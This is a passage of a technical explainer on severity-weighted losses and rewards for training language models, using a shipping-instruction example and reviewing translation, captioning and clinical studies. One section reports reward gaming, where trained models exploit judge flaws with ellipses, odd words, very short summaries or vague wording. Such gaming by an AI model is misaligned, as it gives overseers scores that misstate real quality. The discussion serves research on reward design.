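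A second judge can remove many false alarms. If the heavy penalty required both judges to agree, and their mistakes were independent, about 16 deserved penalties and 4 undeserved ones would remain. Real judges probably make some of the same mistakes, because their developers trained them on similar text. For a destination, a better solution is to have an ordinary program compare the state in the instruction with the state in the customer's record. The program makes no mistakes of judgement, but it is only as reliable as the record.

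### How a model comes to exploit its judge

A model trained to maximize a judge's score can learn to produce bad text that the judge overrates, which researchers call reward gaming. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen with small models in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a judge on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked minor and major error spans, then used its word-by-word scores to train a translation model. The experts had left 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, so the judge gave ellipses very high scores. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The model's BLEU score, on a scale of 100, was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 once it began.

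In another run the overrated word was "conduct". A sentence about countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission came out saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this did not prevent the gaming.

Even a highly accurate judge can mislead a model trained on its scores. In an experiment with Sudoku puzzles, Pang and colleagues deliberately labelled some invalid grids as valid, all of them ending in 7. These made up 0.05 percent of the judge's training examples, and the judge still classified 99.3 percent of its test examples correctly. But when they trained a model on the judge's scores, about 85 percent of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 percent of all its grids were valid. The test used the same kind of grids the judge had learned from, while training moved the model towards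 the few grids that the judge got wrong.

A model can also improve its score by leaving things out. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a judge that checked whether its summaries were faithful to the articles. More than 90 percent of the summaries were one or two tokens long. Summaries that short contain almost nothing that could be false, and the judge's training data included none shorter than seven tokens.

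The shipping model could gain in the same way. In the earlier example, orders say only "Portland" and 90 percent of customers mean Maine. If the judge has the full address, writing "Portland, Maine" loses 0.1 × 0.9 × 400 = 36 points on average, while writing "Portland" loses nothing if the judge marks only false words. A clerk who sees "Portland" can call the customer, but a program that prints labels may reject the order or choose a Portland itself. Vaguer wording has a similar advantage. "By the end of the week" is harder to mark as false than "by Friday", but cartons that arrive on Saturday may be too late for the customer. Penalising missing or vague destinations, quantities, deadlines and handling instructions would remove much of this incentive.

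Errors can also shift to categories the judge doesn't grade. If it grades only names, numbers and negations, training won't discourage the model from replacing "Keep upright" with "Lay flat". Adding one category at a time may not keep up with these shifts. Pang and colleagues suspected that if they banned the overrated words, their model would switch to others, or to less obvious patterns that people would struggle to recognise.

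Newer but less direct evidence comes from large translation systems, which developers often tune using automatic judges. Lavie and colleagues examined how this tuning affected the 2025 competition. They measured how well each judge's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking, then repeated the calculation without the systems that might have been tuned this way. Agreement improved most noticeably for the COMET family, the judges developers are most likely to tune against. It hardly changed for strong general language models, with correlations moving by −0.009 for GPT-4.1 and +0.002 for Claude 4. We would expect this if tuning had raised COMET scores more than it raised quality, although the excluded systems may have differed in other ways too.

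Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with a judge that helped to train it. Pang and colleagues recommend repeatedly having people mark the model's latest outputs and retraining the judge on them. This can correct the judge after the model starts exploiting a new flaw in it, provided the annotators notice.

### When a wrong score does no damage to learning

Some of a judge's mistakes have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies wrong rewards by their effect on how fast the true reward rises during reinforcement learning. A wrong reward is harmful if it slows or reverses the rise, benign if it has little effect, and beneficial if it speeds the rise up. These categories describe only the effect on learning, so a reward error can be benign even if it lets through a misdirected shipment that is a serious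 loss to a customer.

A judge's error can be benign. For the policy that wrote "Oregon" 2 percent of the time, the earlier formula gave a push of −0.018 on that answer. If the judge mistakenly gave "Oregon" a score of 0.3 instead of 0, the push would be −0.012. Training would still make the wrong state less likely, but more slowly at first.

Wrong scores for very improbable texts also do little harm to training, because texts with such low probability barely affect the model's updates. If a model names the wrong state once in 10,000 instructions and the judge never detects the error, training goes almost as it would with a perfect judge. But in a million instructions the model still makes 100 such errors, which cost 40,000 dollars.

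Shang and colleagues' proof covers only a limited amount of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer a text must be at the start for the guarantee to hold, with the required probability shrinking exponentially. An overrated text that is merely uncommon can therefore still become dominant, so the proof does not contradict the Sudoku experiment, where only 0.1 percent of the correct solutions ended in 7 and training made that ending dominant.

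More surprisingly, some errors in the reward help training. Suppose a model often writes a mediocre text and rarely the best one. An accurate reward raises the probability of both, but the mediocre text gains faster because the model produces it more often. Once the model writes almost nothing else, it has few other texts to compare with the mediocre one, and learning nearly stops. In a simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best text a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy settled on the mediocre text and stayed there for a long time. When they wrongly gave the mediocre text −1 as well, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best text is rare enough at the start, though the proof assumes a much simpler policy than a language model.

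Partial credit for texts that are only slightly wrong can hinder training, which complicates the case for grading errors by severity. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests that each set two conditions, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition met, and the other gave a point only if both were met. When one condition was much easier for the model at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only that condition with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. In some further tests with one easy and one hard condition, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing failed, so starting difficulty alone doesn't determine which reward works better.

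Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward models work well for training. Developers usually compare reward models by how often they rank a better text above a worse one. The researchers' revised measure doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse text still scores below the model's average, since training will discourage that text anyway. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used a further reward model as the reference for text quality. The revised measure usually predicted improvement better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing between two judges for the warehouse would learn more from a short trial run with each, after which people count the wrong destinations by checking the texts against the customers' orders.

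## How can severity weights be built into training?

Training can apply a severity weight to the loss on existing texts, to comparisons between two texts, or to the reward for texts the model writes. The same weight has a different effect in each case. In some preference methods, a heavier weight makes training correct the error less.

### Weighting the loss on existing texts

In next-token training, a developer can multiply the loss at each token by a weight:

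loss = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + w₃ ln p₃ + …)

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that many recent training methods are versions of this formula. With every weight at 1, it is the ordinary loss.

Weights change which improvement training makes first. In the earlier comparison, better spelling of "cartons" cut the loss by 0.59 and a better choice of state cut it by 0.10. A weight of 7 on "Maine" is enough to make the better choice of state the larger reduction. With a weight of 400, it cuts the loss by 38.

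This weight applies to the correct word, so the loss is still the same whether the model gives a 0.1 chance to "Oregon" or to the harmless "ME". To separate the two cases, the formula needs a term for the wrong word. A developer could add the expected cost at that position, 400 times the probability of "Oregon", which is 40 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Shen and colleagues also discuss negative weights, which make unwanted tokens less likely. Training on a faulty instruction with a weight of −1 on "Oregon" would lower that word's probability. But this loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 4.6, and cutting it from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers it by another 4.6, although the first step saves about 40 dollars per instruction and the second saves 40 cents. The developer therefore has to cap the term, or training will keep reducing the probability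 of an error that has almost disappeared.

### An Arabic medical model

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, give one weight to each training example instead of each token. They fine-tuned ten small language models on 32,000 patients' complaints, each with a reply from a health professional. A classifier estimated the probability that a complaint was non-critical, neutral or critical, and the example's weight was

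w = α × P(non-critical) + β × P(neutral) + γ × P(critical)

Their "balanced" setting used 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for α, β and γ. The "mild" setting used 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the "strong" one 0.25, 1 and 1.75. The balanced setting scored best for all ten models. The table shows three of them:

| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2-Base | 54.04% | 59.71% | 59.75% | 66.14% | 65.91% |
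| AraGPT2-Medium | 59.16% | 60.14% | 60.48% | 67.18% | 60.55% |
| Dialect-ar-gpt-2021 | 60.41% | 60.73% | 62.12% | 67.13% | 60.52% |

The size of these gains is hard to explain, because the weights barely differed between complaints. The classifier gave a complaint about a lump in the neck probabilities of 32, 32 and 36 percent, and one about gum trouble caused by tooth decay 37, 35 and 28 percent. In the balanced setting, the neck complaint has a weight of 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.54 = 1.02 and the gum complaint 0.955, a difference of 7 percent. The difference is about 3 percent in the mild setting and about 10 in the strong one. It would be odd if a 7 percent difference in weight raised AraGPT2-Medium's score by seven points while differences of 3 and 10 percent did almost nothing.

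The classifier was also right only about 52 percent of the time. It labelled 46 percent of the complaints non-critical, so a rule that called every complaint non-critical might do nearly as well. Alansary and colleagues don't name the measure behind their percentages or give separate results for critical complaints. Their gains could therefore come entirely from better replies to non-critical complaints, such as those about gums.

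Even with an accurate classifier, this method would weight mistakes by the seriousness of the situation, not of the mistake itself, as Yu and colleagues' exam rewards do. In an order for lamps, "cartons" and "not" would have the same weight.

### When weights wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less and less effect as it continued. This may be because training pushes up the score of the correct word in proportion to w × (1 − p), where w is the word's weight and p is the probability the model gives it. For a correct word with a weight of 400, the push is 40 when p is 0.9 and 0.04 when p is 0.9999. At the same p, a word with a weight of 1 gets a smaller push in the same direction. If the network is large enough to fit every training example, every loss approaches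 zero, even when multiplied by 400.

Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which keeps a network's parameters small. But the weights' strength then depends on an unrelated setting, which makes them hard to use. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weights' declining influence more to the loss function than to the network's size. With the usual loss, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. The weights stayed effective with losses whose gradient shrinks more slowly.

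Both studies mainly concern classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly. No model can do that with orders that say only "Portland" if some of those customers mean Maine and others mean Oregon. The weights keep their effect on such orders, as in the earlier calculation where counting some orders 19 times moved a probability from 5 to 50 percent. They could lose it when a model is fine-tuned for many passes over a small set of unambiguous orders, which it may learn to fit perfectly. A developer who fine-tunes this way should check whether the heavy weights still change the model's mistakes at the end of training, not just during the first pass.

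### Preference pairs with a margin

DPO scores each text by β ln(π/π_ref) and trains on the gap between the scores of a better text and a worse one. A developer can record how much worse the second text is as a margin m, which the gap has to exceed before training eases off:

loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). In ordinary DPO, m is zero.

If β is 0.1, a developer could set the margin to 0 for the pair with "catrons" and to 0.1 × ln 400, or about 0.6, for the pair with "Oregon". Training then pushes equally hard on both pairs only when it has improved the odds against "Oregon" 400 times as much as the odds against "catrons". If the two errors were equally likely at the start, the wrong state would then be about 1/400 as likely as the misspelling, and the two errors would do the same harm on average.

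The size of the margin depends on β. If the developer forgot to multiply by 0.1 and used a margin of 6, the formula would require the odds to improve by an extra factor of about 10²⁶. That is far more than a warehouse needs, and training the model towards it might make the model worse at everything else.

Another option is to multiply the whole loss for a pair by 400, but this produces a much larger push at the start of training than a margin does. At that point the gap is zero for every pair, and an unweighted pair has a push of 0.5. A weight of 400 raises that to 200, while a margin can never raise it above 1.

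Weights can be applied to single tokens when calculating the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's contribution by its own weight before summing the contributions. If the two responses differ only in the state they name, this lets training concentrate on "Maine" and "Oregon" rather than the words after them.

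A very heavy weight in this position has the opposite of its intended effect. If raters choose "Maine" over "Oregon" 99 percent of the time, the target gap in the formula is 4.6. With β at 0.1 and a token weight of 1, the model's log odds have to move by 46. Because the formula multiplies this change by the weight, a token weight of 400 reduces the required change to 4.6 / (0.1 × 400) = 0.115, which improves the odds by only 12 percent. To make training do more about a severe error, the developer should include its severity in the margin or multiply the whole loss by it.

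### Important for learning or costly in the world

Yang and colleagues set their weights without using the severity of mistakes. They measure how strongly each token affects the model's most confident prediction at the end of the text, then mix the result with a bell curve that favours the middle. The curve is meant to correct language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text. In the shipping instruction, counting each word as one token, the curve gives "Maine" its highest value, 1, because it is the sixth of eleven words. "Cartons" gets 0.55 and "not" gets 0.35, although the lamps may be crushed if "not" is left out. If the instruction began with "By Friday", the value for "Maine" would drop to 0.77, although mistakenly sending the shipment to Oregon would cost just as much.

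The method averaged 62.3 on general tests, including 67.0 on a programming test and 75.7 on an instruction-following test. Yang and colleagues report that it did better than existing methods. These results suggest that the weights help a model learn, but they don't show whether it makes fewer serious mistakes.

Weighting words by how informative they are can give too little weight to words whose omission is a severe error. Shen and colleagues argue that frequent, easy words take up most of a model's training, while rarer, more informative words get too little. Several methods they review therefore reduce the weight of easy words or leave them out. "Not" is a frequent word, and after "Do" in a warehouse's instructions it may be very easy to predict. These methods could therefore exclude it from training, even though omitting it one time in a thousand might still be the warehouse's most expensive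 error.

Costly words are hard to find by statistics alone. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that gives extra weight to clinically important tokens. One version looks for words that are distinctive in one generated report compared with the others for the same image. If seven of eight shipping instructions said "Maine" and one said "Oregon", this method would pick out "Oregon", but it would also pick out the misspelling "catrons" if only one instruction contained it. It would miss a dropped "not", because the omission leaves no unusual word to pick out.

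### One score for the text or one for each token

When the whole text receives a single reward, the penalty for a mistake applies to every word. Suppose a model writes an instruction beginning "Send 40 cartons to Portland" twice, once with the correct state and once with "Oregon", and the rewards are 0 and −25. The average is −12.5, so training raises the probability of every word in the first text and lowers that of every word in the second, with equal force. These effects cancel out for the shared opening, leaving a net effect only on the state and the words after it. The comparison isolates the error because the texts differ in only one place. Two versions of a 500-word letter may differ in a hundred places, and training then needs many more attempts to identify which difference caused the penalty.

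A judge that marks error spans can provide the location directly. Ramos and colleagues gave each token a reward according to the severity of the error it belonged to, and changed the training objective from

R(text) × ln π(text)

to

R₁ ln π(token₁) + R₂ ln π(token₂) + R₃ ln π(token₃) + …

They also adapted PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. It uses a second network to predict future rewards and compares each token's results with that prediction. PPO gave better translations than the simple formula above, so they used it for their main experiments.

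A token that overlaps an error span gets that span's grade, and a token that overlaps several spans gets the worst of their grades. If the judge marks "Portland, Oregon" as critical, "Portland" loses points too, although the city's name is right. If the model's vocabulary splits "Oregon" into two tokens, both lose points, so the same mistake counts twice.

### The translation experiments

Ramos and colleagues trained three translation models: NLLB, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and two larger language models, Tower and Gemma. They first gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on human translations, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from xCOMET. They had 242,000 examples for English and French and 42.3 million for English and German, though they stopped each run when the rewards levelled off.

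The table compares one severity-based score for the whole text with a reward for each token. Both use xCOMET's error spans, and the figures are COMET22 scores.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | One score per text | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English to German, 2018 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German to English, 2018 | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English to French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
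| NLLB, French to English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English to German, 2024 | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English to German, 2024 | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma, English to German, 2024 | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Training with a reward for each token gave better results in all seven cases. It also gave better scores every time on BLEURT, an automatic measure of a different kind from COMET22 and the judge.

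On the French tests, chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, moved sharply the other way, falling by about seven points. Ramos and colleagues attribute the drop to translations that used different words from the reference but kept the meaning. They examined German translations where chrF fell and xCOMET rose, and found that people preferred the new versions. That is good evidence for the German examples, but the explanation fits the French results less well, because the word-overlap score BLEU rose on the same translations. If the model had moved away from the reference wording, BLEU should have fallen too.

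Human ratings were less one-sided than the automatic scores. Two professional translators rated 200 translations from the 2018 English-to-German test on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before reinforcement learning | One score per text | One reward per token | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translator | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Second translator | 54.2 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 60.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped both with token rewards and with a single overall score, but the translators did not clearly prefer token rewards. In this comparison, the overall score was xCOMET's own rather than one calculated from error spans.

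On the 2024 test, where many texts were longer, token rewards did better. Tower's translations averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than with one score per text, and the gain was greatest for the longest texts. This fits the idea that a single score makes it harder to tell which words were wrong as a text gets longer. But using token rewards only for longer texts and one score for shorter ones gave a COMET22 of 73.20, below the 74.66 for token rewards throughout, so knowing where the errors are seems to help in short texts too.

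Ramos and colleagues did not count critical errors separately before and after training, so these measurements don't show whether the models made fewer grave errors. xCOMET already labels critical spans, so a count would have been easy to add, but a different judge or a person would need to check the final count.

### Why did 8, 4, 2, 1 work best?

The table shows the COMET22 scores for the five severity maps that Ramos and colleagues tried on English-to-French translation. The score before reinforcement learning was 86.01.

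| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Loss for a critical error ÷ loss for a minor one | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 25 | 85.97 |
| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 82.20 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 87.17 |
| Their own reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 7 | 85.90 |

Only one mapping from severity to reward improved the score. With MQM's weights, training with token rewards did slightly worse than training with one score for the whole text, which reached 86.08. The advantage of token rewards in the main results therefore depends on the mapping as well as on knowing where the errors are.

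Gradual steps may not explain the best map's success. The reversed version's values also double from one grade to the next, but it reached only 85.90. By xCOMET's score, the reversed map gained about a quarter of a point over the starting model, while the best map gained more than a point.

The rewards in the best map are all positive, and those in its reversed version are all negative. But positive rewards alone can't be the explanation, since the worst map has no negative values either.

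The two gradual maps also space the grades differently. The penalty for a word is the number of points it loses compared with a correct one. Minor, major and critical errors lose 4, 6 and 7 points in the best map, and 1, 3 and 7 in the reversed version. So the best map penalizes "Oregon" less than twice as much as "catrons", and is closer to uniform scoring than the MQM map or the negative one. The experiment therefore gives little support to steep severity weights, at least for average translation quality.

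The sign of the scores can still matter because it can favor longer or shorter texts. With the best map, the correct eleven-word instruction gets 11 × 8 = 88 points and the one with "Oregon" gets 81, but one more correct word would raise the faulty instruction to 89, above the correct one. With the negative map, the full correct instruction gets −11 points and "Send 40 cartons" gets −3, so leaving out the destination raises the score. Reversed MQM gives 25 points for each extra correct word, which may be why it did so badly. Ramos and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update reduces the advantage of longer texts, so these incentives are probably weaker in practice than in these calculations.

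Testing two more maps would help separate the explanations. One would use rewards of 0, −4, −6 and −7, which have the same spacing as the best map but no positive values. The other would use 8, 7, 5 and 1, which have the same spacing as the negative map but are all positive. Comparing output lengths would show whether the model was adding or dropping words. Each map would also need several training runs, because the binary, MQM and negative maps ended within 0.1 points of each other.

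### Severity weights for image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests severity weights where errors and omissions compete. It trains a model to write long descriptions of images. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. It then gives each error one of three severity grades. The simpler of two rewards is

reward = 1 − (sum of the weights of the caption's errors) / (largest weight × number of differences)

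The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Suppose a similar judge finds four differences between a shipping instruction and a reference. If the only error among them is "Oregon", which has the highest severity grade, the reward is 1 − 1.6/(1.6 × 4) = 0.75. If the only error is "catrons", which has the lowest grade, the reward is 1 − 1/(1.6 × 4) = 0.84.

The formula divides by the largest weight, so raising that weight makes severe errors matter more only by reducing the loss for milder ones. When the weight for "Oregon" rises from 1 to 1.6 and then to 2, its loss stays at 0.25, while the loss for "catrons" falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and then to 0.125.

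The second reward compares the caption's errors with those of the reference, so a caption scores above one half if it has fewer or milder errors. The experiment with different weights used this version. It started from a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 10,000 images with eight captions for each, and tested the results on 160 images that people had described:

| Weights | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
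|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Steeper weights cut false claims by 39 percent but nearly doubled missing facts. The judge probably graded false claims as more severe than omissions, so steeper weights favored leaving a fact out over risking a false claim. That may be a good trade for an image caption. For a shipping instruction, it depends on which fact is missing, since omitting a "not" does far more damage than omitting a description of the boxes.

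The total number of errors fell from 2.67 to 2.36 and then to 2.24, but these counts give every false claim the same weight. Severe errors probably fell too, but we can't confirm that from the totals, because the model might have removed mostly mild ones. Gemini 3 Pro also did the scoring in both training and testing. Three people checked about 300 of its labels and found 87 percent correct. Another judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with it moderately on the number of false claims in each caption and less on missing facts, so the trade-off is more credible than the exact numbers.

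*ClaimDiff-RL* also reports that when the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, the model learned to write short, cautious captions with fewer false claims but many more missing facts. Its score for counting objects correctly dropped from 44.1 to 37.0, even when the judge had a reference caption. With the relative reward, it rose to 49.8. For a warehouse, where wrong quantities can be expensive, this counting score is more useful than an average over all kinds of detail.

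The reward also has safeguards against evasion. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a middling reward instead of a perfect one. Repeated phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" reduce the score once they exceed an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Without such a rule, a model could avoid the penalty for "Oregon" by writing "Maine or Oregon".

### Clinical reports

Medicine has clear reasons to treat errors unequally, and researchers have begun to build this into rewards. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write X-ray reports. One part of the reward concerns the concluding section, where a radiologist states the diagnosis. A program extracts the conditions it mentions and compares them with those in a human report. Each condition c then contributes

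w_c × (1 if correctly reported, −1 if missed, −1 if wrongly reported)

and nothing if neither report mentions it. Conditions such as a collapsed lung have larger weights.

This reward treats a missed condition as worse than a false alarm. If a patient has a collapsed lung, reporting it earns w and missing it loses w, a difference of 2w. If the patient doesn't have one, a false report loses w and saying nothing earns 0, a difference of w. If q is the probability that the lung has collapsed, reporting it earns w(2q − 1) on average and leaving it out earns −wq, so the model earns more by reporting it whenever q is above one third.

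The weight w cancels out of that comparison. A larger weight puts more emphasis on a collapsed lung than on other conditions during training, but the model should still report it only when its probability is above one third. In the warehouse, missing a needed "Do not stack" cost 19 times as much as adding an unneeded one, and the right threshold was 5 percent. A single weight per condition can't express such a ratio, so the designer needs separate weights for misses and false alarms.

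On a large public collection of chest X-rays, the full method reached an F1 score for diagnoses of 0.394, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.368 without the reward for the conclusion. Because this comparison removes the entire reward, not just the severity weights, the gain may come simply from rewarding correct diagnoses. Du and colleagues don't state the weights, test equal weights or count missed critical conditions separately.

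Rewards without severity grades can also improve clinical texts. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes training a model on a claim-by-claim score for factual support and completeness. In an evaluation by GPT-5, the trained model omitted and invented less than the model it started from. To show that severity weights help, a study has to compare them with an ungraded reward like this one, not only with a model that has had no reinforcement learning.

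The choice of what to score can matter more than the weights. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes reports on rare diseases, combines six rewards. Across four weightings of these rewards, the average result varied by only 1.03 points, from 70.65 to 71.68. Removing the reward tied to the source article's identifier lowered it to 69.83. These weights balance different goals instead of grading errors, but the results suggest that moderate changes in weights may have small effects even when each part of the reward is useful.

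A poorly chosen reward can also produce reports with too little information. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward based on matching medical terms and the relations between them led to very short reports and improved only the measure used as the reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, penalises false diagnostic statements more than false details. To discourage such gaming, it scales the penalty by how well the answer does its main task, and applies the full penalty only when the answer is good enough. A model that can't yet write a useful answer therefore gains little by cutting it short. However, a grave falsehood in a poor answer brings a smaller penalty than the same falsehood in a good one, even though it is just as dangerous to the patient who reads it.

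All these methods fix the balance between types of error before anyone uses the model. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a setting that users can change afterwards. An emergency department could set it to include more possible findings in its reports, and a routine screening service could set it to include fewer false ones. A warehouse that switches from towels to lamps could use a similar setting to add "Do not stack" more readily, without training a new model.

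## How large should the penalty for a grave error be?

The natural choice is to make penalties proportional to costs, with 1 point for "catrons" and 400 for "Oregon". A policy's average penalty then equals its expected cost in dollars, so the policy with the highest reward is also the cheapest for the warehouse. But the effect of a 400-point penalty also depends on training, which keeps the model near its starting point, often rescales the rewards, and stops after a limited number of updates, so it may not find that policy.

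### Reward minus a charge for drift

Developers usually train a model to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the texts y that the model writes. As in DPO, β sets how strongly training keeps the policy π close to the starting model, π_ref. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this as the standard objective, whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

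The best policy under this objective is the exponential one from the earlier "Portland" example, with β in place of τ. *EXACT* (2026) derives it from the fact that, at the optimum, the reward minus β ln(π/π_ref) is the same for every text. If it were higher for one text than for another, the model could gain by moving a little probability towards the higher one. Comparing a faulty text, which loses a penalty P, with the correct text then gives

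new odds of the error = old odds × e^(−P/β)

The odds here are the probability of the faulty text divided by the probability of the correct text. Physicists call this kind of distribution a Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If β is 1, a penalty of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 0.37 and a penalty of 5 multiplies them by 0.0067. The table applies this to the earlier policy that wrote the correct instruction 88 percent of the time:

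| Penalty for "catrons" | Penalty for "Oregon" | Share with "catrons" | Share with "Oregon" | Cost per 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | 2% | 8,100 dollars |
| 1 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.80% | 3,224 dollars |
| 5 | 5 | 0.08% | 0.015% | 62 dollars |
| 1 | 5 | 4.0% | 0.015% | 99 dollars |
| 1 | 25 | 4.0% | Almost 0 | 40 dollars |

If misspellings and wrong states carry equal penalties, misspellings remain five times as common, however large the penalties are. If the penalty is 1 for a misspelling and 5 for a wrong state, misspellings become 273 times as common. Raising the penalty for "Oregon" from 1 to 5 saves about 3,100 dollars per thousand instructions, while raising it from 5 to 25 saves only another 59 dollars. A penalty of 400 would save almost nothing more. Because an error's frequency falls exponentially as its penalty rises, the penalty only has to grow with the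 logarithm of the error's cost.

Setting both penalties to 5 also costs the warehouse less than setting them to 1 and 5, because the formula leaves out the trade-off between errors that makes unequal penalties useful.

The formula also predicts a far larger reduction in errors than training achieves. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05. If β is 0.04, a penalty of 1 divides the odds of an error by e^25, or about 72 billion, so even a uniform penalty of 1 should eliminate both errors. Trained models still make errors because the usual algorithms only approximate this objective and stop long before the optimum. A network also can't adjust the probability of each text separately, and some orders don't contain the information needed to get them right. The size of a penalty therefore matters mainly because of how it changes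 the updates made before training stops, and these depend on the algorithm.

### What happens in a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model write several texts for the same prompt. It scores each one by

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Texts with positive scores become more likely and texts with negative scores less likely. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread.

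Suppose seven of eight instructions are correct and get a reward of 0, while one contains an error and gets a penalty of P. The average reward is −P/8, so the faulty text is 7P/8 below average. The standard deviation is √7 × P/8. The faulty text's score is its difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, which is −√7, or about −2.65. P cancels out, so the score is the same whether the penalty is 1, 25, 400 or a hundredth of a point that the judge took off by mistake. Che and colleagues show that if only one text in a group of G has a nonzero reward, it scores √(G − 1), with a plus or minus sign, whatever the size of the reward.

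Now suppose six instructions are correct and get a reward of 0, one contains the misspelling "catrons" and gets −1, and one contains "Oregon" and gets −25. The average reward is −26/8 = −3.25 and the standard deviation is 8.23. The misspelling's normalized reward is (−1 + 3.25)/8.23 = +0.27, so the update reinforces it.

| Group of eight | Each correct text | "catrons" | "Oregon" |
|---|---|---|---|
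| Seven correct, one "catrons" | +0.38 | −2.65 | |
| Seven correct, one "Oregon" | +0.38 | | −2.65 |
| Six correct, one of each | +0.40 | +0.27 | −2.64 |

Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes −2.65 to −2.47 and +0.27 to +0.26.

When each error is usually the only one in its group, GRPO gives a wrong state the same score as a misspelling. Since this policy misspells "cartons" five times as often as it names the wrong state, training again pushes hardest against the less serious mistake. Less often, training reinforces the misspelling because another text in the group names the wrong state. When one text in a group has "catrons", the chance that at least one of the other seven has "Oregon" is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. Even then, correct texts gain more than the misspelling, so "catrons" need not become more common overall.

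Larger groups lose less information. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the direction of GRPO's update approaches that of the ordinary update. In a group of 1,000 with 100 misspellings and 20 wrong states, "catrons" would score about −0.11 and "Oregon" about −7. But writing a thousand instructions for every order would be very expensive.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The change was meant to stop the division from giving some questions more weight than others because of their difficulty. It also makes the penalty reflect severity again when an error is the only one in its group. "Catrons" then scores −0.875 and "Oregon" −21.9, a penalty 25 times as large.

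In the group with both errors, however, the misspelling scores +2.25, because the average is still −3.25. In a group of eight with one of each error, the misspelling gets a positive score whenever the penalty for the wrong state is more than seven times the penalty for the misspelling. With penalties of 1 and 5, the misspelling would score −0.25.

Over many groups, these accidents average out, and the expected push on a text depends on whether its reward is above or below the policy's overall average. With penalties of 1 and 25, that average is −0.6, so training pushes against misspellings. With penalties of 1 and 400, it is −8.1, and a text with a misspelling is better than average until wrong states fall to about one text in 450. A proportional penalty therefore makes training reduce wrong states first and misspellings later, if at all.

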